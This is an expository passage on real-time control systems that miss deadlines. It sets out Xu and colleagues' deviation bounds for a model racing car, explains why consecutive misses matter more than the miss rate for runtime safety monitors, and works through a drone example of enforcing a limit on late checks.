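Xu and colleagues measure safety by the machine's greatest deviation from the path it would have followed without misses. They apply this measure to a model of a small racing car whose controller runs every 20 ms. After a miss, the controller abandons the calculation and sends a zero command. The deviation combines sideways position and heading, and the safety limit is 0.01.

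| Most misses allowed in a row | Is the car stable? | Upper bound on deviation | Proved safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.0070 | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | 0.0169 | No |

"Stable" here means the car eventually returns to its path. It does in both cases, but with two misses in a row it may first deviate too far. The bounds are conservative, so the second result does not prove the car is unsafe.

A miss percentage would not distinguish these cases. The first proof requires that the controller never miss two deadlines in a row. It therefore covers a controller that misses every second deadline, a miss rate of 50%, but may not cover one with a miss rate of only 2%, because its misses could be consecutive.

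A few test runs can understate the deviation that missed deadlines cause. In one example, Xu and colleagues required a controller to meet at least one deadline in any three cycles. The first two runs they sampled each missed two deadlines out of five, and the larger deviation was 0.0482. A later run that obeyed the same rule deviated by 0.3157, more than six times as much.

A safe design can include a high miss rate. In one experiment, researchers scheduled five simulated car controllers on a processor that could run only two of them in each 20 ms period, so the controllers missed at least 60% of their deadlines on average. The researchers used random sampling to find promising miss patterns, built a schedule from them and calculated each system's exact path under that schedule. All five systems stayed within their safety limits for the 100 periods tested, from one starting state each.

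These results apply to control tasks with known equations, where the command repeated after a missed deadline comes from a controller that engineers have analysed. They do not cover safety checks on a learned controller, where the repeated command may be the one the monitor should have stopped.

Consecutive misses matter because each one delays the intervention by another period. Suppose a monitor runs 20 times a second, and the motors repeat the last command whenever a check is late. If three checks in 20 are late but never two in a row, a drone flying at 2 m/s travels at most 10 cm further before the monitor intervenes. If all three are consecutive, it can travel 30 cm further. The miss rate is 15% in both cases, but a 20 cm safety margin is enough only in the first.

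Xu and colleagues note that a late command may do little harm in steady motion but much more during a critical manoeuvre. Some checks are slowest when many obstacles are close, so misses may cluster when the machine is in most danger. The miss rates of up to 2.83% that Musau and colleagues measured on their model racing car therefore cannot show on their own whether the late checks were harmless.

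A safety case needs a limit on consecutive misses and a way to enforce it. A schedulability analysis may be able to prove that the system stays within the limit. If it can't, protected code can count the late checks. With a 20 cm margin, the drone can repeat its last command after two late checks in a row, but if a third is late, the temporal enforcer must make it hover.
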